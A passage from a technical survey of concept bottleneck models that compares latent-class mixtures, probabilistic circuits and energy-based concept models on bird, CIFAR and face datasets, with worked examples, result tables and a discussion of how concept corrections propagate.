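p(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) ∏ⱼ p(cⱼ | k, x), with p(cⱼ = 1 | k, x) = σ(μⱼ(x) + bₖⱼ).

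Here πₖ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to latent class k, and μⱼ(x) is the image's own logit for concept j. The number bₖⱼ, which is the same for every image, raises or lowers that logit in class k.

Two latent classes are enough to model the dependence in the blurred photograph. A "yellow underneath" class has weight 0.4 and gives probabilities of 0.97 for a yellow breast and 0.98 for a yellow belly. The other class has weight 0.6 and gives probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10. The probability that both are yellow is then 0.4 × 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.38, and the probabilities of the other three combinations are also correct to two decimals.

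Computing p(c | x) takes a sum of K terms, with no sampling. An SCBM's estimate, by contrast, is biased. The average over its samples is right on average, but the negative logarithm of that average tends to be too high. The LC-CBM's training loss is

−log p̂(y | x) − λ log p(c | x) − α log p(y | c).

The middle term is the exact concept loss. The last term trains the label predictor on the true concepts, which it will receive once a user has corrected every concept. The class term still needs ten samples from each latent class, so its computation grows in proportion to K.

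Training from random starting values can go badly when there are many latent classes. Park therefore first groups the training images by their concept labels alone, using expectation-maximisation (EM). EM alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and recomputing how common each concept is within the groups. The resulting group sizes and concept frequencies become the starting values, which the network then learns to adjust from the images.

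On CUB, one latent class contains mostly Brewer's Blackbirds, along with some Rusty Blackbirds, Groove-billed Anis, American Crows and others. These birds come from three families, but all are uniformly black. Another class contains gulls and the Laysan Albatross, which all have dark backs and white bodies.

Such a mixture can match any distribution over present-or-absent concepts if it has enough latent classes, but it may need very many. For example, it would need about a million to match twenty pairs of concepts that are perfectly linked within each pair and unrelated across pairs, whereas a Gaussian could come close with twenty covariances. The mixture suits images that fall into a manageable number of types, such as photographs of birds.

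Park also added latent classes to the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector. Class accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.1% on CUB and from 70.8% to 74.4% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 42.4% to 41.9%, which is within the variation between runs.

### Circuits of sums and products

*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes the class in the joint distribution and replaces present-or-absent concepts with attributes that take one of several values, such as a traffic sign's colour. An image network outputs a probability for each value of each attribute. A probabilistic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications, represents the joint distribution of the attributes and the class.

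The circuit's inputs are statements such as "colour = red", which count as 1 if true and 0 if false. Product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes add theirs with weights. In an invented circuit with three rules, the top node could add

0.5 × [red, octagon, stop sign] + 0.3 × [red, circle, speed limit] + 0.2 × [blue, circle, turn left],

where each bracket is a product of three inputs. To find the probability of a speed limit given a circle, the program sets both colour inputs to 1 because the colour is unknown. It computes 0.3 with the class fixed to "speed limit" and 0.5 with every class input set to 1. The answer is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

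This gives exact answers if the circuit meets two conditions. The branches under a product node must concern different variables, and those under a sum node must concern the same ones. Any conditional probability then takes at most two passes through the circuit, each in time proportional to its size. The LC-CBM's mixture has the same shape as the traffic sign circuit, with one sum over K products, but its weights depend on the photograph. The circuit of Chen and colleagues has fixed weights and never receives the image. The image enters only through the attribute probabilities:

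p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | a) ∏ₖ p(aₖ | x), summed over every combination a of attribute values.

The product on the right expresses the same independence assumption as the standard CBM. Chen and colleagues defend it by arguing that an image contains complete information about its attributes. This isn't true of a blurred photograph, and they acknowledge research suggesting that the assumption limits such models. The circuit therefore models how attributes and classes occur together across the dataset. That is enough to answer a conditional query without a photograph, but not to identify which attributes are linked in a particular ambiguous image.

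Training has three stages:

1. The image network learns the attributes. Each attribute's loss is divided by the logarithm of its number of values, so that those with many values don't dominate.
2. The circuit is either learned from the training labels or built from rules. In the rule-based version, each observed combination of attributes and class becomes a product node, weighted by its frequency.
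3. The class loss fine-tunes the whole model. In practice, Chen and colleagues kept the circuit fixed at this stage and adjusted only the image network.

They also prove that if the attributes suffice to determine the class probabilities and are independent given the image, the expected error of the class prediction is at most the sum of the attribute errors plus twice the circuit's error. They measure each error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Four attribute errors of 0.02 and a circuit error of 0.01 would give an expected class error of at most 0.10.

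The table shows class accuracy in percent on four tasks: adding two handwritten digits, recognising German traffic signs, sorting celebrity faces into 127 groups built from their attributes, and recognising 50 kinds of animal.

| Model | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.1 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 93.4 |
| CBM | 98.6 | 99.8 | 16.6 | 82.3 |
| Learned circuit | 99.2 | 99.9 | 33.7 | 87.3 |
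| Rule-based circuit | 99.2 | 99.9 | 31.7 | 68.5 |

Some of the large gain on faces may come from grouping concepts into attributes rather than from the circuit. When Chen and colleagues grouped a CBM's concepts this way but kept its linear label predictor, concept accuracy rose from 32.5% to 45.0% on faces and from 82.2% to 89.7% on animals.

Animals are difficult for the rule-based circuit because each attribute can hold only one value, while a zebra is both black and white. To train the circuit, the program picks one of the values at random, which produces many rare combinations. Before fine-tuning, accuracy on animals was only 23.5% with the rule-based circuit and 68.5% with the learned one, so fine-tuning produced much of the final accuracy. Fine-tuning uses only the class loss, so nothing in that stage keeps the attribute probabilities accurate.

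The model is also limited because it sums over every combination of concept values. The four traffic sign attributes have 3,120 combinations, which a program can easily sum over, but CUB's 112 concepts have far too many. Chen and colleagues did not test the model on CUB.

### Accuracy before any correction

Park trained most of the other models with the same image networks. The table gives class accuracy in percent, followed by the joint negative log-likelihood (lower is better), which is the average of −log p(c | x), where c is the full set of true concept values. The autoregressive figures come from experiments by Vandenhirtz and colleagues.

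| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3 / 16.6 | 68.8 / 49.4 | 38.0 / 316.8 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 69.2 / – | 68.9 / – | – |
| Global SCBM | 67.7 / 13.0 | 70.1 / 37.2 | 39.8 / 244.7 |
| Per-image SCBM | 69.9 / 9.2 | 70.9 / 37.3 | 38.2 / 240.1 |
| LC-CBM | 72.4 / 1.2 | 71.5 / 33.2 | 40.0 / 224.7 |

The likelihood gap on CUB is large. A value of 16.6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6 in 100 million for the true set of concepts, 9.2 to about 1 in 10,000, and 1.2 to about 0.3. But CUB has at most 200 different sets of concept values. A program that ignored the photograph and gave each species' set a probability of 1/200 would score 5.3, better than either SCBM. Models that can store a list of typical sets therefore have an advantage on this dataset. Park tried 10, 50 and 200 latent classes, so the largest version could use a separate class for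 each species.

The two CIFAR datasets are a fairer test because their concept labels vary within a class. The LC-CBM still has the best likelihoods there, but its lead over the SCBMs is much smaller, and some of that lead may come from the upward bias in the SCBM estimates. The LC-CBM also did better on artificial data whose concepts came from a Gaussian, which should suit an SCBM. It scored 53.0 against 65.1 for the per-image SCBM. This suggests that the SCBM's results depend on how hard the Gaussian model is to estimate and train, as well as on what it can represent.

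Models with better joint likelihoods did not reliably predict classes more accurately. On CIFAR-100, the per-image SCBM improved the likelihood by 77 over the hard CBM, but accuracy barely changed. The LC-CBM's advantage in accuracy is clear on CUB and small on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over the global SCBM is within the variation between runs. Vandenhirtz and colleagues likewise concluded from their own experiments that no method was clearly best before corrections.

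The weight λ on the concept loss can matter more than the choice of model. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raised the LC-CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 75.0%, while average concept accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 86.1%. This gain of 3.8 points is larger than the gap between the hard CBM and the LC-CBM in the table, which is less than three points.

### Size and training time

Park also measured the cost of the concept layer alone, using 256 image features and batches of 64 images.

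| Model | Parameters, 100 concepts | Parameters, 900 concepts | Training step, 900 concepts | Training memory, 900 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 26 thousand | 231 thousand | 6 ms | 221 MB |
| Per-image SCBM | 1.3 million | 104 million | 68 ms | 979 MB |
| LC-CBM, K = 10 | 29 thousand | 243 thousand | 11 ms | 225 MB |

The SCBM is large because of its triangular matrix L. With 900 concepts, L has 900 × 901 / 2 = 405,450 entries, and the network needs 257 parameters to predict each one from the image. A global covariance stores one set of entries for all images, so by the same arithmetic the layer would need only about 640,000 parameters.

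With around 100 concepts, the concept layer is a small part of the whole network, so modelling dependencies between concepts adds little running time. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found no difference in running time between an SCBM and a hard CBM on CUB, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that training took about 13% longer. The computational burden becomes serious with many hundreds of concepts, as in CIFAR-100, where Vandenhirtz and colleagues cut the number of samples from 100 to 10 to save memory.

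The LC-CBM's low computational requirements are for 10 latent classes, but it reached its best accuracy with a different number. At that 10-class setting, its accuracy was 70.8% on CIFAR-10 and 38.6% on CIFAR-100, about the same as the per-image SCBM's, and its likelihood on CIFAR-100 was slightly worse, at 245.9. With 200 latent classes, the layer would still have fewer than half a million parameters at 900 concepts, but each training step would draw 2,000 concept vectors per image instead of 100. On CIFAR-100, 50 latent classes gave much of the improvement in likelihood, at 233.1.

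### Choosing a model

Accuracy before any concepts are corrected is, by itself, a weak reason to choose one of these models over a hard CBM. The number of concepts, the form of their dependence and the available computing time are better grounds for the choice.

| Situation | Suitable model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The image nearly always settles every concept | Hard CBM | A correction to one concept leaves the others unchanged |
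| A modest number of concepts with complicated dependence, and time to spare for each prediction | Autoregressive CBM | It samples concepts one at a time |
| The user wants one chart of how all the concepts are linked | Global SCBM | The covariance is the same for every image |
| About 100 concepts, with links that vary between images | Per-image SCBM | Its size grows with the square of the number of concepts, and its likelihood is an estimate |
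| A trained CBM must remain available unchanged | Post-hoc SCBM | The evidence comes from one dataset |
| Hundreds of concepts, or images that fall into recognisable types | LC-CBM | Someone must choose K, and many unrelated links need many latent classes |
| A few attributes with several values each, known rules, or questions that involve no image | Neural probabilistic circuit | It treats attributes as independent given the image and sums over all their combinations |

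## Building and running an energy-based concept model

Unlike the normalised models in the previous section, ECBM, the energy-based model of Xu and colleagues, assigns a score to each combination of image, concepts and class. Each score is easy to compute, and the network that produces it can link the concepts in complicated ways. But turning the scores into probabilities is hard because it requires summing over every combination.

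### From energies to probabilities

An energy function E gives every combination of values a number, which is low when the values fit together. In their slides, Xu and colleagues use the example of a bird photograph, which should have a low energy with the label "bird" and a higher one with "cat" or "dog". The Boltzmann distribution turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(v) = e^(−E(v)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(−E(v′)), summed over every combination v′.

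The normalising sum Z is called the partition function. Raising a combination's energy by 1 makes it about 2.7 times less probable relative to the others. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out, only differences between energies affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every energy multiplies e^(−E(v)) and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe how one energy function defines the joint distribution and all the conditional ones, and only the normalising sum changes. When the model predicts from a photograph alone, the sum covers every combination of concepts and class. Once a user confirms that the bird has a yellow breast, the sum covers only the combinations with a yellow breast, and the model doesn't need retraining.

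Second, energies can be added. Since e^(−(E₁+E₂)) = e^(−E₁) × e^(−E₂), a combination is probable under the summed energy only if E₁ and E₂ are both reasonably low. Dai and Du caution that this works only if the individual energies are accurate and have suitable relative scales.

With 112 concepts and 200 species, Z has about 10³⁶ terms for each photograph. The standard CBM avoids this sum because each concept's two probabilities add up to 1 separately. An energy that links all the concepts generally has no such shortcut.

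### ECBM's three energies

ECBM's joint energy is a weighted sum of three parts:

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c E_concept(x, c) + λ_g E_global(c, y).

- The **class energy** is low when the species fits the photograph.
- The **concept energy** adds up one term per concept, each of which is low when that concept's value fits the photograph.
- The **global energy** is low when the whole set of concepts fits together and fits the species. It doesn't use the photograph.

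Only the global energy links the concepts. The class energy gives the photograph a direct path to the predicted species that bypasses the concepts, so ECBM is not a strict bottleneck, despite its name. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' extra layer from the activations to the class has the same role as the class energy.

Classes and concepts enter the networks as embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers. Each species has one embedding, u, and each concept has two, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". An image network first reduces the photograph to a list of features z. The class energy is then

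E_class(x, y) = w · ReLU(z ⊙ û + z) + b,

where û is the rescaled species embedding, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and w and b are learned. The concept energy has the same form, with v⁺ or v⁻ in place of the species embedding. The global energy combines the species embedding with the concept embeddings in a similar way. Because the energies share embeddings, training one of them can also change the others.

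### An example with two concepts

Suppose the only concepts are "yellow breast" and "yellow belly", and the only classes are A, which usually has both, and B, which usually has neither. All the weights are 1. The photograph gives no direct evidence for one class over the other, so both class energies are 0. It gives slight evidence that each concept is absent, so each concept has an energy of 1 if marked present and 0 if marked absent.

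| Class | Breast | Belly | Concept energy | Global energy | Total | e^(−total) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.097 |
| A | yes | no | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| A | no | yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| A | no | no | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| B | yes | yes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| B | yes | no | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
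| B | no | yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| B | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.719 |

The seventh column adds up to Z = 1.391. Adding the probabilities in the four rows for class A gives p(A | x) = 0.20, and adding those in the four rows with a yellow belly gives p(belly | x) = 0.17.

The concept energy alone would give a yellow belly a probability of e^(−1)/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.27. The joint model lowers this because the photograph also suggests that the breast isn't yellow. That makes class B more likely, and class B rarely has a yellow belly.

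ECBM predicts the combination with the lowest energy, which here is class B with neither concept. The program can find this combination without computing Z, since Z is the same for every row, but it needs Z to calculate the combination's probability of 0.72.

### Training the three energies

Each energy has its own loss, equal to the energy of the true answer plus the logarithm of a normalising sum over candidate answers:

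- L_class = E_class(x, y) + log Σₘ e^(−E_class(x, yₘ)), summed over the species.
- L_concept = Σₖ [E_concept(x, cₖ) + log(e^(−E_concept(x, cₖ=0)) + e^(−E_concept(x, cₖ=1)))], with two terms in the sum for each concept.
- L_global = E_global(c, y) + log Σ e^(−E_global(c′, yₘ)), summed over every set of concepts c′ and every species.

Minimising the first term lowers the energy of the true answer, while minimising the second raises the energies of all the candidates, especially those to which the model assigns the highest probability. Training minimises L_class + 0.3 L_concept + 0.3 L_global.

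The class and concept losses are ordinary. L_concept is the standard CBM's concept penalty, with each logit written as the difference between two energies. In the example, the logit for a yellow belly is 0 − 1 = −1, which gives the same probability of 0.27.

Xu and colleagues replace the 10³⁶-term sum in the global loss with a sum over a much smaller set of candidates, a technique called negative sampling. The "negatives" are the candidates other than the true answer.

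The paper doesn't describe how the program picks these negatives, but the choice affects what the global energy learns. If every negative keeps the true concepts and changes only the species, training determines the probability of each species given the concepts, but not how common each set of concepts is. In the example, adding 5 to both classes' global energies for a yellow breast and belly would leave this loss unchanged but make birds with both extremely rare under the joint model. The program also needs negatives with altered concepts to learn which concepts go together.

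Two details suggest that the global energy may mainly have learned to predict species from concepts. In their appendix, Xu and colleagues convert it into p(y | c) using a sum over species only. Skirzyński and colleagues, who followed the official code when they tested ECBM, also describe the global term as predicting the label from the concepts. Neither detail is conclusive evidence of how the original program chose its negatives. Even if the global energy learned only to predict species, it would link the concepts indirectly, because concepts that are evidence for a species are also evidence for its other concepts.

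During training, the program also flips a fifth of the concept values in a fifth of the examples before passing the values to the global energy. For an affected bird photograph, that is about 22 of the 112 values. This is meant to make the global energy less sensitive to the mistakes that predicted concepts will contain.

Separate losses make training manageable, but no loss compares the combined energy with the data, so the sum can give the wrong probabilities even if each part is accurate. For example, suppose 10% of birds have a certain marking, and a photograph is too blurred to show it. The concept energy correctly gives the marking a probability of 0.10, and so does the global energy, because that is how common the marking is in the dataset. Adding the two energies multiplies the probabilities, so the marking gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 against 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for its absence. The combined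 probability is about 0.012 instead of the correct 0.10, because the sum counts the same information twice.

### Predicting by gradient descent

ECBM can't check all 10³⁶ combinations to find the one with the lowest energy, so it searches by gradient descent. During the search, each concept can take any value between 0 and 1, and the class can be a mixture of species whose shares add up to 1. All the networks and embeddings stay fixed. The official code page lists training and this search as separate programs.

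For each photograph, the search works as follows:

1. The program gives every concept and species a starting score.
2. A sigmoid turns each concept score into a value ĉₖ between 0 and 1. A softmax, which is the same idea for several options, turns the species scores into shares.
3. The program blends each concept's two embeddings as ĉₖv⁺ + (1 − ĉₖ)v⁻, and multiplies each species embedding by its share.
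4. It computes the joint energy and how that energy would change with each score.
5. It moves every score a little in the direction that lowers the energy, then returns to step 2.
6. When the energy stops falling, it rounds each concept to 0 or 1 and picks the species with the largest share.

The example shows why the starting scores matter. Suppose the energy of a blend is the average of the table's energies, weighted by the blended values. If both concepts start at 0.5 and the classes have equal shares, the search first lowers both concept values, because each concept adds 1 to the energy. Class B then has less energy than class A, so its share grows. The search ends at class B with neither concept, the combination with the lowest energy.

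If the search instead starts with both concepts at 0.9 and class A at 0.9, it ends at class A with both concepts, which has an energy of 2. Changing one concept there raises the energy to 3, and changing the class raises it to 5, so the search stops, even though changing all three together would lower the energy to 0. The published algorithm doesn't specify the starting scores.

The blended embeddings add another uncertainty. In training, the networks receive only pure "present" or "absent" embeddings, so the losses do not constrain the energy of a half-present concept. The search still has to pass through these blends to reach an answer.

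For the search, Xu and colleagues weight the class, concept and global energies in the ratio 1:1:0.01. The small global weight reduces the double counting, but it also weakens the links between concepts. In the example, this weight would return the belly's probability to 0.27 and put class A at 0.50, almost as if the concepts and classes were unrelated. The learned global energies might be much larger than those in the example, so the ratio alone doesn't show how strong the links are in practice.

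### The 2024 results

Xu and colleagues tested ECBM on CUB, AWA2 and CelebA. AWA2 has photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, and their version of CelebA sorts celebrity faces into 256 classes using eight concepts. The table shows how often each model got every concept right for an image and how often it got the class right, both as percentages of images. The two reduced versions of ECBM come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a model.

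| Model | CUB: all concepts | CUB: class | CelebA: all concepts | CelebA: class | AWA2: all concepts | AWA2: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 36.4 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 24.6 | 80.3 | 90.7 |
| CEM | 39.6 | 79.6 | 45.7 | 33.0 | 79.6 | 90.8 |
| ECBM | 71.3 | 81.2 | 47.8 | 34.3 | 85.4 | 91.2 |
| ECBM, class energy only | – | 82.5 | – | 26.5 | – | 90.9 |
| ECBM without class energy | 68.0 | 72.6 | 46.4 | 17.5 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
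| Standard network | – | 82.6 | – | 29.1 | – | 92.9 |

On CUB, ECBM got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of photographs, compared with 39.6% for CEM, the best of the other models. Accuracy on individual concepts rose much less, from 96.5% to 97.3%. Xu and colleagues take the larger gain as evidence that ECBM captures how concepts interact.

CUB's species-level labels make such a gain easier, because a program that recognises the species can look up all 112 concepts in a list. The standard network recognised the species in 82.6% of photographs, so looking up the concepts of each predicted species would have got every concept right in at least 82.6% of them, compared with 71.3% for ECBM. AWA2 also has one set of labels per species, and the same method would score at least 92.9% there, compared with 85.4% for ECBM.

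ECBM's lead is much smaller on CelebA, where labels differ from face to face. It predicted all eight concepts correctly for 47.8% of faces, compared with 47.3% for ProbCBM.

ECBM also outperformed Koh and colleagues' best CBMs on their bird images with shuffled, misleading backgrounds, reaching 58.4% class accuracy compared with 51.8%. Xu and colleagues took the older models' figures from the 2020 paper, which used a different image network, so some of the gain may come from ECBM's newer network.

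### How much do the links contribute?

On CUB, the class energy alone reached 82.5% class accuracy, slightly more than the complete ECBM's 81.2%. Without the class energy, accuracy fell to 72.6%, below that of the ordinary CBM. So ECBM's accuracy on CUB depends on the direct path from image to label, and adding the concepts doesn't improve it. Skirzyński and colleagues likewise say that ECBM predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept.

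The CelebA results look more favorable to the combined model, whose class accuracy of 34.3% was higher than that of either reduced version or the standard network. This could mean that the links help during prediction, or that learning the concepts gave the image network better features.

Xu and colleagues also changed the three weights used in the search, one at a time. These are some of their results:

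| Class : concept : global weight | CUB: all concepts | CUB: class | CelebA: all concepts | CelebA: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 68.0 | 75.6 | 45.6 | 16.6 |
| 1 : 1 : 0.1 | 68.0 | 79.5 | 45.6 | 32.2 |
| **1 : 1 : 0.01 (chosen)** | **71.3** | **81.2** | **47.8** | **34.3** |
| 1 : 1 : 0.001 | 67.9 | 80.5 | 45.5 | 32.6 |
| 1 : 1 : 0.0001 | 67.9 | 80.5 | 45.5 | 32.6 |
| 0.01 : 1 : 0.01 | 67.9 | 75.6 | 45.6 | 16.6 |
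| 4 : 1 : 0.01 | 67.9 | 80.6 | 45.5 | 32.7 |
| 1 : 0.01 : 0.01 | 67.9 | 79.9 | 45.6 | 32.9 |
| 1 : 2 : 0.01 | 67.9 | 79.8 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| 1 : 4 : 0.01 | 67.9 | 79.8 | 45.5 | 32.9 |

Class accuracy depends heavily on the weight of the class energy relative to the global energy. When the two weights are equal, as in the first row and in the row 0.01 : 1 : 0.01, accuracy drops to 75.6% on CUB and 16.6% on CelebA, close to the results without a class energy.

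The global weight barely affects concept accuracy. Outside the chosen setting, ECBM got every CUB concept right for about 68% of photographs whether the weight was 1 or 0.0001. At 0.0001, the links should have almost no effect on the search unless the learned global energies are very large. Yet class accuracy on CelebA at that weight was still 32.6%, well above the 26.5% for the class energy alone, so most of the gain there seems to come from learning the concepts during training.

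The result for the chosen setting is hard to explain. Doubling the concept weight from 1 to 2 lowers the CUB concept figure from 71.3% to 67.9%, but doubling it again changes nothing. Moving any other weight in either direction also gives about 68%. Settings close to a real optimum would normally do somewhat better than those farther away. The rows may come from different trained models, although the paper doesn't say so. If they do, the 71.3% isn't comparable with the rest of the table.

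Even 68% is far above the CBM's 36.4%. But the version without the class energy also reached 68.0%, and only the concept loss trains its image network, since the global loss doesn't take the photograph as input. The concept loss treats each concept separately, as a standard CBM's does. Havasi and colleagues' hard CBM also reached 68.0%, though with a different network and training. Much of ECBM's lead may therefore come from comparing it with an unusually weak CBM.

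The global energy could still help during training through the embeddings it shares with the concept energy. The ablation can't measure this effect because it doesn't include a model trained with the other two energies but without the global one.

### Later tests by other researchers

Park ran the official ECBM code with the same image networks as the other models in that comparison. ECBM's class accuracy was 69.7% on CUB, 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and 37.6% on CIFAR-100. It scored between two and three points higher than the hard CBM on CUB and CIFAR-10 and about half a point lower on CIFAR-100. The latent class model did better than ECBM on CUB and CIFAR-100 and about equally well on CIFAR-10. ECBM's accuracy on individual concepts was higher than the hard CBM's by less than half a point on each dataset. ECBM was the only one of these three models with a direct path from the image to the class,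 so its small advantages over the hard CBM may not come from linking the concepts.

Learning concepts can also make ECBM's class predictions worse, as it did in the robot task. When Skirzyński and colleagues removed the concept losses, average accuracy rose from 66% to 77% on robots with unfamiliar feet, and from 80% to 86% on robots whose feet the concept list described.

The other task was to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid exactly when all of them hold. The program could leave difficult boards to a person and aimed for 99% accuracy on the rest. Without help, ECBM handled 53% of the boards, the ordinary CBM 80%, and a standard network 3%. ECBM's results varied between training runs, with a standard error of 12 points. ECBM seems to benefit from concepts when they fully determine the answer, although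 the simpler CBM did better here.

### EQ-CBM: a separate energy for each concept

*EQ-CBM* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses energies to represent uncertainty about each concept. The model has no direct path from the input to the class, so it predicts the class from the concepts alone.

Each concept has two stored vectors, q⁺ for "present" and q⁻ for "absent". For a new photograph, the network produces a mean and a spread for each concept and draws a random vector v from that distribution. An energy network then compares v with the two stored vectors and outputs two scores, which a softmax turns into the probability that the concept is present. The model passes whichever stored vector fits v better to a single linear layer, which predicts the class from the chosen vectors. This layer therefore receives one of two fixed vectors per concept, much as the label predictor in a hard CBM receives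 0 or 1.

Each stored vector is a running average of recent examples, so it changes slowly during training. When a training image has the concept, the program updates q⁺ to 0.95q⁺ + 0.05v. When the concept is absent, it updates q⁻ in the same way.

Kim and colleagues also train the energy with negatives, which they generate by Langevin sampling. The sampler starts from a random vector and takes 20 steps towards lower energy, adding a little random noise at each step. Training then lowers the energy of vectors from real images and raises that of the generated ones. A penalty stops the energies from growing without limit. Because the sampler moves towards low energy, it can reach vectors to which the model wrongly gives a low energy, which a fixed list of negatives might miss.

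The model also computes an uncertainty for each concept from its two scores. If d is the difference between them, the formula simplifies to

u = 1 / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) − 1).

Equal scores give an uncertainty of 1, and a difference of 4 gives about 0.15. Since the difference d also determines the concept's probability, ranking concepts by this measure gives the same order as ranking them by how close their probabilities are to 0.5.

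The table compares class accuracy in percent and includes Kim and colleagues' own run of ECBM. They used six CelebA concepts and a smaller image network than Xu and colleagues.

| Model | CUB | CelebA | AWA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 79.0 | 42.6 | 95.7 |
| ECBM | 77.1 | 35.0 | 94.6 |
| EQ-CBM | 79.3 | 56.6 | 96.0 |

On CUB and AWA2, EQ-CBM's lead over CEM is within the reported uncertainty. On CelebA it leads by 14 points, but its accuracy on individual concepts is 90.6%, only 0.4 points higher than CEM's, so better concept predictions are unlikely to explain the difference. ECBM did worse than CEM on all three datasets, the reverse of Xu and colleagues' result.

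EQ-CBM doesn't solve the yellow belly problem because it has no energy term that depends on more than one concept. Adding separate energies is equivalent to multiplying separate probabilities, so its concepts are as independent given the image as those of a standard CBM.

### Energy-based work since 2024

Researchers have since used energy functions in concept models that generate images. Each concept has an energy that guides the generator, and a user can combine concepts or ask for one to be absent.

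Recent work on classifiers with linked concepts has mostly used other kinds of joint distribution. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes ECBM, models based on Gaussians, and models based on causal graphs as different ways to let one correction affect related concepts. Park prefers a mixture of latent classes because ECBM can't compute the exact probability of a set of concepts and has to run a new search after every correction.

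## Correcting a concept and updating the rest

A correction has three steps. The program fixes the concept at its true value, updates its predictions of the other concepts, and predicts the class again. In models that predict the class from the concepts alone, the last step is an average over what the other concepts might still be:

p(y | x, c_S) = Σ p(y | c) p(c_rest | x, c_S), summed over every value of c_rest.

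Here S is the set of corrected concepts, c_S holds their true values, and c_rest holds the remaining concepts. The models differ mainly in how they compute p(c_rest | x, c_S).

### When only the corrected concept changes

In a standard CBM, the second step changes nothing. Only the corrected concept and the class prediction can change.

For soft CBMs that pass logits to the label predictor, Koh and colleagues use the percentile rule. A concept corrected to "present" gets its 95th-percentile logit, which 95% of training images fall below, and one corrected to "absent" gets its 5th-percentile logit. If these are 4 and −6 for "yellow breast", correcting a bird's logit of −1 to "present" raises it to 4 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.98. The rule keeps the corrected logit within the range that the label predictor received in training.

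This can go wrong in two ways. If the logit for yellow breast was already 5, confirming the concept lowers it to 4. Vandenhirtz and colleagues point out that in a model with linked concepts, this would also push the other concepts in the wrong direction. The rule can also fail when a concept is rare. If only 3% of images have a marking and the concept predictor ranks them all correctly, the 95th percentile belongs to an image without the marking. Correcting the concept to present could then give it a negative logit. The rarest of the 112 bird concepts are found in just 5% of the species, right at the limit where this problem begins.

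### Corrections in the 2020 experiments

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues simulated a user who supplied the radiologists' values one concept at a time, in an order chosen on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Because most of those values came from a single radiologist, they suggest that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only a study with real users could establish this.

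The label predictor's training affected the results. The independent CBM, whose label predictor trains on true concepts, was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models before any correction but better once all ten concepts were correct. In a joint model with a very low weight on the concept loss, replacing every concept with its true value slightly increased the error.

A label predictor with a single linear layer gained less from corrections than a three-layer network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference in gains.

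For the birds, the simulated user answered questions about groups of concepts, so one answer about wing colour set "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing colour at once. The questions came in random order, and it took several answers to produce a large gain. The independent model again gained most. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule partly explained this. Their joint model that passes on probabilities doesn't need the rule, and it responded better to corrections than the one that passes on logits.

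### Concept embeddings and practice corrections

A concept embedding model (CEM) passes a vector for each concept to the label predictor. From the image, it computes two vectors per concept, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It then mixes the vectors:

e = p e⁺ + (1 − p) e⁻.

Correcting a concept to "present" sets its probability p to 1, so the label predictor receives only e⁺ for that concept. This vector still comes from the image and can carry details that no listed concept describes. The other concepts keep their probabilities, as in a standard CBM.

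A correction can give the label predictor an input it rarely received in training. Suppose the network wrongly gives "yellow breast" a probability of 0.1 for a photograph. In training, e⁺ made up only a tenth of the mixture for similar photographs, so the class loss did little to make e⁺ useful for them. After the correction, e⁺ is the whole input for that concept.

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which introduced CEM, addresses this with RandInt, a method that makes random corrections during training. For each concept, RandInt has a fixed chance of replacing the predicted probability with the true value. Raising that chance caused a slight drop in accuracy before corrections but made later corrections much more effective.

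*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises RandInt for treating every concept as equally likely to need correcting, and for penalising a wrong class equally however many corrections the model has received. Its alternative, IntCEM, learns during training which concepts to ask about and penalises a wrong class more heavily after more corrections.

These methods prepare the label predictor for corrected values, but they don't pass a correction on to other concepts. The post-hoc SCBM did both when Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with simulated corrections.

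### Searching the energy again

In ECBM, a correction rules out every combination that disagrees with it. Xu and colleagues write the updated distribution as

p(c_rest, y | x, c_S) = e^(−E(x, c, y)) / Σ e^(−E(x, c′, y′)),

where the sum covers every class y′ and every set of concepts c′ that has the corrected values.

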